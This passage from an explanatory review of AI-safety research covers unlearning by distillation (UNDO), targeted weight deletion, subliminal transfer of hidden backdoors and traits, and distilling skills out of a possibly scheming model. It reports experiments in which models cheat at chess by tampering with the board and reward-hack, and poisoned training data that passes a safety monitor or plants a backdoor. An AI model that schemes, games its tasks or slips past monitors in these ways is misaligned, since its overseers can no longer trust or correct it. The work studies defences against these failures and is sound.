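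Robustness and compute both rose with $\alpha$. For language, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even $\alpha=0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement, but its robustness initially rose more steeply with compute. At $\alpha=0.6$, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the data-filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute used to train that model, and again needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

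The saving is probably smaller than this, because this measure of compute counts training steps. An ordinary step uses about a third of its compute to run the network forwards and the rest to find the gradient. Distillation also runs the teacher forwards, which adds about a third to each step's compute if the teacher is as large as the student. If the steps are otherwise equal, 60% to 80% of the steps would take about 80% to 107% as much compute as training the data-filtered model.

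The stopping rule also gives UNDO a slight advantage. Unlearning had already lowered the arithmetic teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction by eight points, and distillation could stop with the student another four points lower.

The amount of noise mattered much less than the amount of shrinking. In a separate sweep on the language task, Lee and colleagues combined four values of $\alpha$ with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Full-strength noise helped when $\alpha$ was only 0.1. At higher values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ made little difference, and weaker noise usually worked as well as full-strength noise or better. The compute needed for the repair also depended mainly on $\alpha$.

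UNDO did clearly better than two other methods designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the outputs, and representation noising scrambles the model's internal activity on forget data. Both methods lost much of their effect after 500 steps of relearning, whereas UNDO with $\alpha=0.6$ stayed fairly close to the data-filtered model.

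### A test on weapons-related knowledge

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues tried UNDO on the biology and cybersecurity parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and prepared teachers with either maximum entropy or RMU. The damage step shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise ($\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0$). The repair step used 300 million tokens of educational web pages, Wikipedia and conversations written by other language models.

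Some attacks trained on the benchmark's own forget and retain texts, and others on questions and answers made from them. Some also shrank the weights by another 5% before training, in case that loosened the suppression. For each method, Lee and colleagues reported the attack that worked best. They ran every attack on UNDO as well, so that they wouldn't pick only attacks that hurt the other methods.

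UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both kinds of teacher, but it lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 4.88 points on average. Judged on both robustness and general knowledge, it was among the best methods for biology and competitive for cybersecurity, but it did not clearly lead in either.

This makes the slower relearning harder to interpret, because a model that has lost some general ability may learn everything more slowly, including biology. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) warns about this problem in robustness tests, since an update that wrecks a model can look like successful unlearning.

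More damage was not an option in this experiment, because the model didn't recover from it:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last score is what random guessing would get on four-option questions. Yet $\alpha=0.6$ was the setting that beat the other methods on language and arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and the repair used 300 million, or 0.015% of that. At the rates the small models needed for $\alpha=0.6$, it would have taken 400 to 700 billion tokens. Gemma also received less than half the roughly 700 million tokens that the far smaller 100-million-parameter language model needed. Lee and colleagues also lacked Google's original data, which might cover the lost skills better than their mixture did.

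Their explanation is plausible, but the lower MMLU score could also result from overlap between the hazardous knowledge and the subjects MMLU tests, which include biology and computer science. If the same weights support both, a longer repair might restore the MMLU score but also make the hazardous knowledge easier to relearn. Repeating the experiment with 3 billion and then 30 billion tokens would help decide between the two explanations. If MMLU recovers and relearning stays slow, the repair was too short. If relearning speeds up as MMLU recovers, more compute won't solve the problem. Using a model with public pretraining data would also show how much the choice of data matters.

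### Damaging only the weights that matter

UNDO damages the weights behind English grammar as much as those behind virology, and most of the compute goes into repairing damage that was unnecessary. In an online discussion of the work, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger called the results underwhelming for this reason. As Roger read the results, closing half the gap to the data-filtered model took around 30% of the compute of training from scratch. Roger had hoped for nearly full robustness at about 1%, and guessed that adding noise to the right weights could achieve it. Roger also thought that a compute-heavy UNDO run offered little over ordinary distillation into fresh weights, though one that used little compute might be a useful trial before distillation.

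UNDO's developers agreed that targeted noise was promising. They advised against treating the percentages as fixed, because companies may have faster ways to distill. They also suspected that they had pretrained their small models too briefly, which would make the compute for distillation look large by comparison. They thought that how well targeting works would depend on the capability. A single fact may be stored in a small part of the network, but deception needs several skills, such as tracking what is true and what the other person believes, and these are probably spread through many of the weights.

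The best evidence for targeting comes from Chen and colleagues, who delete selected weights and use no distillation. They look for weights that matter more on forget text than on retain text. If $W$ is a weight and $x_f$ and $x_r$ are the average strengths of its input on the two kinds of text, its scores are roughly

$$\text{forget score}=|W|\,\frac{x_f}{x_r},\qquad \text{retain score}=|W|\,\frac{x_r}{x_f}.$$

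A weight of 0.5 whose input has strength 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text scores 2 for forgetting and 0.125 for retaining, so it is a good candidate for deletion. The choice of weight also affects how easily an attacker can undo the deletion. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so training on harmless text hardly changes a weight whose input is near zero on that text. This protection is weaker if the attacker has forget data.

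In one test, researchers used either RMU or targeted deletion to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts about invented authors. They then trained the model on a mixture of forget and retain data, and measured how much of the forgotten text they could extract, on a scale from 0 to 1. This training raised the score from 0.105 to 0.742 after RMU, and from 0.099 to 0.201 after targeted deletion. For a model that had never learned the facts, the score rose from 0.064 to 0.071. Targeted deletion reduced the model's general usefulness more than RMU did.

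They also tried the method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters. The attacker in this case trained only on retain data:

| Method | Cybersecurity, before attack | Cybersecurity, after attack | MMLU, before attack | MMLU, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% | 79.1% |
| Targeted deletion | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% | 70.7% |

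Targeted deletion kept the cybersecurity score down, though still well above the 25% expected from guessing, and it lowered MMLU by twelve points, more than UNDO did in Gemma. The attacker's training on harmless data restored four points of MMLU without restoring any cybersecurity knowledge. This accidental result may be the most encouraging one for UNDO, because its repair step is supposed to do the same thing. Deleting selected weights and then distilling from an unlearned teacher might therefore work better than either method alone, but nobody seems to have tried the combination.

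Which weights move seems to matter more than how far they move. Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues found that the amount of knowledge that came back had a correlation of −0.36 with the total distance the weights had moved and −0.78 with a score that measured whether the changes fell on the right weights, where −1 would mean a perfect ranking. UNDO's shrinking moves the weights a long way without targeting particular ones.

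*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a further argument for being selective. In 50 unlearning runs, the researchers recorded the WMDP score when the model's performance on retain data had changed by 0.1%. Later fine-tuning restored the score to that level at most, so an attacker could reverse only the unlearning that happened after the disruption began. UNDO disrupts the model much more, but it repairs the disruption before an attacker can benefit from it, so the finding may not carry over directly.

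Other methods reset or disturb only some of the weights, which shows that targeting is practical. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) compares the model's gradients with and without the forget data and resets a chosen share of the weights to random values. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) picks weights in a similar way and adds noise to them. In its tests on invented authors, adding noise also slightly improved forgetting when all the weights were trained, lowering the overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.084 to 0.072. These figures measure the model's output after unlearning and don't show how fast it would relearn.

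### Could the old weights carry other traits?

Unlearning targets a capability the developer knows about, but the teacher may also have a backdoor or preference that nobody has noticed. An UNDO student starts with a weakened copy of that hidden trait too. This is a worse starting point than in the usual subliminal learning experiments, where the student starts from the weights the teacher had before it acquired the trait.

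The repair may also pull the student back towards the teacher's weights, for the same reason that imitation passes on traits in subliminal learning. Li and colleagues use the same linear approximation for any student near its teacher. If $g=\theta_T-\theta_S$ is the gap between the teacher's and student's weights, one training step changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^{\top}Jg$, and the inner product of this change and $g$ again can't be negative.

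The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves the distance about the same, whatever text it trains on. When $\beta=0$, the gap is $\alpha\theta_T$, so moving towards the teacher partly reverses the shrinking. That could bring back an unnoticed trait and some of the suppressed knowledge along with the useful skills.

The approximation requires a small gap, so it is reasonable at $\alpha=0.1$, when the student has lost a tenth of each weight, but doubtful at $\alpha=0.6$. This may be another reason why light damage gave so little robustness in the arithmetic experiments.

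Li and colleagues' version of the digit experiment tested only the two extremes. The student recognised 75% of digits if it shared the teacher's starting weights and 10% if it didn't. Transfer between the Pythia models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* weakened gradually as the models had less in common, so it might also fall gradually in UNDO as $\alpha$ rises, but this is a guess.

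Hadley and Gultepe found that noise strengthened transfer, but the noise was the same in teacher and student, so the two still matched. UNDO damages only the student, which should make a match less likely. Work on preventing subliminal learning doesn't resolve this either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares paraphrasing the data, freezing some layers and liminal training, and finds liminal training the most consistent. Kitkana and Arora explain that this method penalises the student for departing from the original model. An UNDO student, however, has no clean original to stay close to.

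No published experiment appears to have damaged only the student and then measured how much of an unrelated trait it regained. A first test on the digit network would take little compute. Researchers could start students from copies of the trained teacher, damaged with values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, train them on the auxiliary outputs alone, and measure digit recognition before and after. The score before training would show how much of the ability survived in the weights, and any increase would show how much imitation restored. A second test could use a language model with a planted backdoor and transfer data that never contains the trigger.

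Pang and colleagues' partial reset succeeded, which gives some reason for optimism about that second test. But they measured attack success and didn't try to retrain the backdoors, so some of what they appeared to remove may only have been suppressed. Until someone runs these tests, a developer who suspects a hidden trait has good reason to start from fresh weights, despite the extra compute.

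## Copying skills from a model whose goals are suspect

Unlearning requires a forget set, and developers defending against backdoors can at least assume that a trigger exists. A developer who suspects a model of having bad goals may have neither starting point, because the model has behaved well in every case checked and nobody can list the cases in which it wouldn't. The developer can still list the skills worth keeping, and could try to copy only those into another model.

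Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed copying skills from a suspect model in June 2025. The suspect model, which might be capable enough to do much of the work at an AI company, would demonstrate its skills, and a weaker model that the developer trusts would learn to imitate the demonstrations. The two models would normally be about the same size, since the purpose is to avoid copying the bad goals rather than to save money.

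### Going back to the base model

In the main version of the proposal, the developer goes back to a saved copy of the base model and teaches it the finished model's skills by distillation. The base model comes from pretraining and only predicts text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training makes whatever behavior earned a high score more likely. If the bad goals came from reinforcement learning, the base model doesn't have them.

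Greenblatt thinks it is reasonable to assume that base models not much stronger than those of 2025 have no coherent harmful goals. Distilling the results of reinforcement learning into the base model takes very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning, so the developer could try several datasets and compare the students. The saving is less certain for pretraining. Greenblatt didn't know, for example, whether distilling GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the compute.

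Suppose a model learned to scheme because it did a lot of reward hacking during training. The developer would first fine-tune it to stop hacking on one set of tasks, which probably takes little data but may leave the scheming in place. They would then collect its solutions to those tasks, delete any that still contain hacks, and train the base model on the rest. With the hacks removed, the base model may never learn to scheme.

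Filtering would have worked less well during the original training. Many of the model's attempts contain some hacking but still teach it useful things, so deleting them all would slow its learning. Reinforcement learning also rewards any hack the filter misses, which makes the model better at producing such hacks. Distillation doesn't reward hacks for getting past the filter, so a less reliable filter can still be useful.

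A more speculative hope is that the student will be less coherent than its teacher. Many sets of goals could lead to the same behaviour on the distillation data, and a student that only imitates might act on one set in one conversation and another in the next. Greenblatt thinks this would be safer than a single consistent schemer, partly because some of the imitated schemers would have worse plans that people could detect. But the student might fit the teacher so closely that it predicts exactly what the teacher would do in other situations.

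If the student only imitates the teacher, labels might help separate skills from goals. During distillation, developers would put the label "Potentially misaligned AI" before the suspect teacher's text and "Fully aligned AI" before text from a weaker but trusted source. A little reinforcement learning under the second label might then get the student to use the teacher's skills without its goals. But it might also bring back the scheming, since the student can already imitate a schemer that performs well.

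### How the goals could come along

Greenblatt describes three ways in which a student could learn all the skills it needs and still end up with bad goals. One is that subtle bad examples get past the filter. If the teacher quietly sabotages safety research, its demonstrations of research will contain sabotage, and the developer may be unable to leave research out of the training data. A scheming teacher could also plant misleading examples.

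Two recent results show that harmful training examples are hard to screen for. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model wrote training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small model misaligned, mostly by using fiction and role-play. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can plant a backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting examples.

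Greenblatt suggests asking the student about its training examples during training. Early on, it is probably too weak to understand the sabotage in them, and by the end it may be willing to lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands the bad examples but hasn't yet acquired the teacher's goals. Training on the most suspect examples last would make this period easier to find.

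Bad goals could also arise in the student from the same pressures that produced them in the teacher. Perhaps training any sufficiently capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer, whatever examples it learns from. Greenblatt considers this case close to hopeless. Better filtering wouldn't help, because the examples wouldn't be the cause.

Harmless demonstrations may also contain enough information about the teacher for the student to rebuild its internal structure, including whatever produces the bad goals. Subliminal learning is a simple case of this, and it is strongest when teacher and student share starting weights. The cheapest version of the proposal is therefore the most exposed to this kind of transfer, because its student is the same base model from which the teacher's reinforcement learning started.

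Dubiński and colleagues showed that a tendency to cheat can pass to a student in this way. In their test, a model plays against a chess program and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. To make a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters cheat, they searched for a fixed vector that led to serious cheating and wins when added to the model's internal activity. This teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

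The teacher then continued 100,000 number sequences. Three students, all starting as the original model, learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. They tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of their games. On average, they tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Students of the unmodified model, or of models with random vectors added, tried in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers doesn't cause cheating by itself. Each student played only 64 games, but the difference is too large for chance to explain.

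The original model could already cheat and sometimes did, so the students only had to learn to do it more often. The same may be true of other kinds of misconduct, since a base model is trained on a lot of text about deception. The experiment used the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't show whether text alone would have had the same effect.

### Mathematics from a teacher that loves owls

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested whether a student could learn a useful skill from a teacher without picking up an unwanted trait. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger but worse at mathematics. A system prompt gave the teacher a preference for owls, wolves or elephants, as a stand-in for a bad goal.

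The student trained on 16,000 of the teacher's answers, 40% to olympiad mathematics problems and 60% to everyday instructions from Alpaca. The researchers had removed answers that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, and any that another language model flagged. They included the everyday instructions because mathematics alone passed on too little of the preference to study. This may be because a mathematical solution leaves the teacher few free choices. A developer who needs only mathematics might therefore be fairly safe training on mathematical answers alone, but many valuable skills, such as research, are much more open-ended.

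Ordinary distillation raised the student's accuracy on olympiad problems from 40% to 77%. About 15% of that gain came from learning the required answer format, and the test left out problems that the teacher couldn't solve, which makes the gain look larger. The student also named the teacher's favourite animal as its own in 34% of answers, up from 1%, even though the two models came from different developers.

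The researchers then tried several ways of changing the data. The table shows averages over the three animals:

| Training data | Names the animal | Olympiad accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 1% | 40% |
| 16,000 answers, seen once | 34% | 77% |
| The same, with prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| The same, with answers paraphrased in pieces | 11% | 73% |
| The same, with whole answers paraphrased | 5% | 53% |
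| 1,000 answers, seen 16 times | 2% | about 77% |

Accuracy was highest with 4,000 answers seen four times each. All the runs had the same number of training steps, and they ranged from 16,000 answers seen once to 1,000 seen 16 times. The preference rose throughout training with up to four passes through the data, but with eight or sixteen passes it rose at first and then fell.

Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student trained repeatedly on the same answers memorises their wording instead of learning the faint pattern behind them. Chance may also play a part. If the teacher's preference raises a common word's frequency from 20% to 22%, the increase stands out over 10,000 places where the word could appear. A sixteenth of the data has only 625 such places, so the preference adds about 12 occurrences, while chance typically shifts the count by about 10. The student can hardly distinguish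 the preference from chance, and repeating the same data adds no new evidence.

The skill is easier to learn from a few examples because every solution shows a method. But only about 400 of the 1,000 answers were mathematical, which seems too few to teach much new mathematics. Early in training, the student began to write long, self-correcting solutions like the teacher's, and its accuracy fell before rising above its starting level. Much of the gain may therefore come from better use of knowledge it already had. Repetition would probably work less well for a skill that takes many thousands of different examples to learn.

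Making many passes through the data doesn't prevent transfer by itself. The chess students made ten passes through their 100,000 number sequences and still learned to cheat. Having few different examples may be what prevents transfer.

Paraphrasing, done by the original Llama model, involved a clearer trade-off. Paraphrasing the prompts did not reduce accuracy, because the teacher's solutions stayed the same, but most of the preference remained. Paraphrasing whole answers removed nearly all the preference and about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy, partly because Llama shortened the long solutions. When Llama rewrote them in pieces of a little over 1,400 characters, the student kept about nine-tenths of the gain.

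The researchers also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's answers with answers from the original Llama. This reduced both the preference and the accuracy, so it offered no better trade-off than using the teacher's answers alone.

Naming the trait during training was more successful. In this method, called inoculation prompting, the student trains with a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves owls, and is then tested with an ordinary prompt. The student should connect the preference with the training prompt and not adopt it in general. Accuracy hardly changed, and the preference fell when the prompt named the right animal. A prompt saying that the student loved animals in general worked much less well. The need for a specific prompt is a serious drawback when nobody knows what the bad goal is.

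An inoculation prompt can also become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained a Qwen model on examples of reward hacking, with a prompt that asked for reward hacking. When they tested the model with that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the training examples were the original model's own clean answers, paired with an ordinary prompt. A developer who names the trait in the prompts for the teacher's data and then mixes in the student's own data could therefore create a backdoor by accident.

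### Restricting what the student learns

Other methods leave the data alone and change the training. Liminal training, the method from *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that penalises departures from the original model, doesn't require knowing the trait. Its loss is

$$L(t)=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\Vert\,q).$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss on the teacher's text, $q_0$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the original model and the student, and $t$ is the progress of training. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. This keeps the student close to the original model at first and lets it move further away later.

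In one set of experiments, five student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were trained on math solutions written by teacher models that favored a particular animal. The students' probability of naming that animal rose by an average of 3.32 points with ordinary training and 0.85 points with liminal training. Their accuracy on school math problems improved almost equally, by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training. The difference was larger for Llama, which gained 34.8 points with ordinary training and 27.5 with liminal training. Applying the liminal training penalty late in training worked less well, perhaps because the student had already acquired the trait.

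These probabilities are averages over all of training, which favours a method that acts early. However, the training curves of students trained with the penalty also stayed closer to those of students with an unbiased teacher.

A developer who knows which trait to block can use a narrower restriction. The method in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* limits how far training can move the student along a direction associated with the trait. It reduced the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

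Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found such a direction without knowing what the trait was. They had one teacher write several datasets, each for a different task, and trained a separate copy of the student on each dataset. Different tasks need different skills, so the weight changes that carry skills should vary between copies, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy similarly.

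Suppose four datasets move the student along the trait's direction by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9, and along a skill's direction by 6, 6, 2 and 2. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 and 1, which points almost entirely along the trait. In a real network nobody knows the two directions in advance, so the method uses the matrix form of the same calculation,

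$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ contains the variances and covariances of the changes.

Egan and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using ten tasks that included continuing lists of names, writing code and summarising news. For each test, they estimated the direction from nine students and removed it from the tenth. They could always remove enough of it to eliminate the animal preference without harming task performance. Subtracting the direction five to eight times over made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer can see what the trait is.

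A suspect model would be harder to clean this way. The teacher in these experiments differed from the original model only in its system prompt, so the preference was the obvious thing for all ten datasets to have in common. Reinforcement learning also changes a model's style and habits of reasoning, and these might be just as consistent across datasets as a bad goal. The method also assumes the trait isn't useful for the tasks. That may be false for reward hacking, which a model learns because it raises its score on some of them.

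### What an animal preference leaves out

Most of these methods have succeeded only against animal preferences, which are much simpler than a tendency to scheme. Prasanna and colleagues point out that their students may have learned little more than to think of a particular animal, as Amjith and colleagues' students apparently did with cats. To inherit a harmful goal, a student would need to learn what that goal is, and perhaps also when to act on it.

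An animal preference also has nothing to do with mathematics, so the student can see the mathematical methods in the answers but can learn the preference only from faint patterns. Anything that masks those patterns helps keep the student from learning it. A bad goal might instead affect how the teacher does its work. If the teacher hides flaws in the programs it writes, training the student on 1,000 of them sixteen times could teach it the flaws as thoroughly as the programming.

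Prasanna and colleagues considered more realistic teachers that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, but these had lost too much of their mathematical ability. Their student also came from a different developer than the teacher, whereas Greenblatt's main proposal uses the teacher's own base model. The chess experiment would make a harder test because its students share the teacher's starting weights and learn real misconduct. Researchers could repeat it with fewer number sequences or with liminal training, and count how often the students still cheat.

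## Testing whether the capability is gone

A distilled model that fails a test on a removed subject may have lost the knowledge, may only have stopped showing it, or may have become too weak to do well at anything. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, the usual benchmarks for unlearning measure suppression well but can't certify removal. To learn more, a tester has to train the model further and compare it with other models given the same training.

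### Running a relearning attack

For hazardous knowledge, the tester needs the distilled student, the unlearned model it learned from and, if possible, a data-filtered model. The test then has four steps:

1. Fine-tune each model on forget data, keeping separate questions for the test.
2. Repeat this at many learning rates. For their small models, Lee and colleagues used ten, from one millionth to one thousandth.
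3. Measure the unwanted capability at regular intervals. For each number of steps, keep the highest score that any learning rate produced.
4. Compare the resulting worst-case curves.

The tester needs to try several learning rates because the best one differs between models. A rate that is too low hardly changes the model, and one that is too high damages it, so a model tested at only one rate can look robust by luck.

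When a large model has no data-filtered version, evaluators can first run the whole procedure on smaller models, where training a filtered version is affordable. They can then compare the large student only with its unlearned teacher.

The attacker's data and methods matter as well as the learning rate. Lee and colleagues describe seven settings for their attacks on the weapons-knowledge benchmark, but their list has eight, the last apparently for biology only:

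| Training data | Length in tokens | Weights shrunk first |
|---|---|---|
| Forget and retain texts | 256 | No |
| Forget and retain texts | 1,024 | No |
| Questions and answers made from both | 256 | No |
| Questions and answers made from both | 1,024 | No |
| Half Wikipedia, half questions and answers | 1,024 | No |
| Forget and retain texts | 256 | Yes |
| Questions and answers made from both | 256 | Yes |
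| Half Wikipedia, half questions and answers | 1,024 | Yes |

They also varied the learning rate within each setting. Representation noising resisted some of the attacks fairly well but was much more vulnerable when the attacker shrank the weights first, so a tester who left out that attack would have rated the method too highly.

### Reading the curves

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the original model answers 74% of four-option questions on a hazardous subject correctly. A tester attacks the distilled student at three learning rates:

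| Invented data: student's accuracy | 0 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 150 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 25% | 26% | 29% | 36% | 52% |
| Medium learning rate | 25% | 28% | 37% | 49% | 58% |
| High learning rate | 25% | 31% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Worst case | 25% | 31% | 40% | 49% | 58% |

The high rate is best for a quick attack and the medium rate for a long one. The tester repeats this for the other two models and compares the worst cases:

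| Invented data: worst case | 0 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 150 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned only | 26% | 61% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Distilled student | 25% | 31% | 40% | 49% | 58% |
| Data-filtered model | 25% | 29% | 37% | 47% | 57% |

Before the attack, all three models score at chance level, so ordinary questions don't distinguish them. After ten steps of the attack, the unlearned model has recovered most of what it lost. Ten steps are far too few to teach the subject from nothing, as the data-filtered model's score of 29% confirms, so unlearning must have suppressed the knowledge and left it in the weights.

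The student's curve stays within three points of the data-filtered model's, which suggests that distillation removed nearly all the knowledge. Interpolating between the measured points gives about 7 steps for the unlearned model to reach 50%, about 190 for the student and about 255 for the data-filtered model. An attacker therefore needs roughly a quarter less training with the student than with the data-filtered model. The difference could be due to remaining knowledge or chance, and repeating the attacks with new random seeds would help to show which.

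If a student relearned the capability much more slowly than the data-filtered model, that would be a warning sign, because the student might be too damaged to learn anything quickly.

### Training on other facts

A relearning attack on forget data is a flawed test of removal because the attack itself may teach the model the answers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from them. If a model retrained on the years of some historical events also regains the years of other events, the retraining can't have taught it those years.

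Their definition of removal is strict. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ the answer to a question that can't be guessed from general knowledge. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

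Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157, retrained the unlearned model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy after the same retraining}}.$$

Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right on average. If the original model scores 80%, removing the capability completely would give a recovery rate of about 31% (25/80), not zero.

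"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate after retraining was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained questions to 25%, retraining brought back much of the knowledge of historical years.

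The results differed for made-up birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, but stayed high with RMU. Knowledge from a short fine-tuning run may be more superficial and easier to erase. Tests on invented authors, which are common in unlearning research, could therefore make a method look more effective than it would be on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

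As a control, Deeb and Roger also gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, slightly above guessing, perhaps because they kept the best result from six learning rates and six passes through the data. A tester should choose the best result in the same way for the control and the student, because otherwise a lucky result can be mistaken for hidden knowledge.

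Passing this test doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing some facts might not expose the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because learning part of a skill helps with the rest even if the skill was removed.

Later researchers have made the attack longer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* trains for 100 passes on the weapons-knowledge questions, averages accuracy over every ten passes, and reports the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of a single lucky measurement.

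### Training on harmless text

An attacker may be able to restore a capability without any hazardous text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models on general background about the subjects of 15 questions from the weapons-knowledge benchmark. They produced this text from public articles, and it did not contain the answers to any test question. Another language model then graded the models' answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. One model scored 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after training on the harmless text, which was close to its score before unlearning.

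Some of this increase might come from learning to write fluently about the subject again, so a tester should also give the same articles to a data-filtered model. In a more controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues found evidence that relearning one half of a strong association can bring back the other half. They made a model memorise lists of names containing "Anthony Mark", then unlearn them, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model wrote "Mark" next every time if the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, but it never did so if the pair had appeared only once.

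*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that when harmless text restores forgotten knowledge, the form of its sentences matters more than their topic. The earlier results had led to the view that text about the forgotten topic works best. The researchers made a model forget ten invented authors and tested whether retraining brought back their full names. They retrained it either on other facts about the ten or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The name questions restored more of the forgotten names, even though they never mentioned the ten. In one case, the other facts restored none, while the name questions needed only a few steps.

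Yoon and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier comparison of topics. The comparison used one pass through each dataset, so models trained on larger datasets got more training steps. Recovery can also peak early and then decline, as Hu and colleagues had observed. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best result from any step, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For one model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as on-topic text.

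A good test therefore includes harmless text on the removed subject and harmless text in the same format as the test questions, with the same number of steps for each. Yoon and colleagues found that this attack recovers less if the developer rewords the forget set in many ways before unlearning.

### How a bad student can pass

A model can easily pass a relearning test by being weak. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) gives an example from image search, where the attacker tries to tell whether a picture was in the training data. One unlearning method reduced the attacker to guessing, as retraining without the pictures would, but only at a setting where the search score fell to 28.2, compared with 70.5 for the retrained model. A gentler setting preserved the search ability, but the attack then worked almost perfectly.

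A test of general knowledge may not reveal this kind of damage if the damage is to subjects close to the removed one. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how RMU affected a Llama model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text badly. Perplexity rose about ten-thousandfold on hazardous text and a hundredfold on related text the model was supposed to keep, but didn't change on Wikipedia text. The tester should therefore include related subjects, such as ordinary biology, and check how fast the student learns a harmless subject that is new to it. If that is slow too, slow relearning of the hazardous subject is little evidence that the capability is gone.

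A student can also pass because the attack was too short or used the wrong settings. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths when attacking a model protected by representation noising, and reached about the same accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

The test may also resemble the unlearning data too closely. A model may learn to fail multiple-choice questions while still being able to explain the answers. Deeb and Roger therefore unlearned facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Gradient difference looked best when all three stages used multiple-choice questions. Testing only with sentences can also miss a remaining capability. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but couldn't get it to complete sentences properly.

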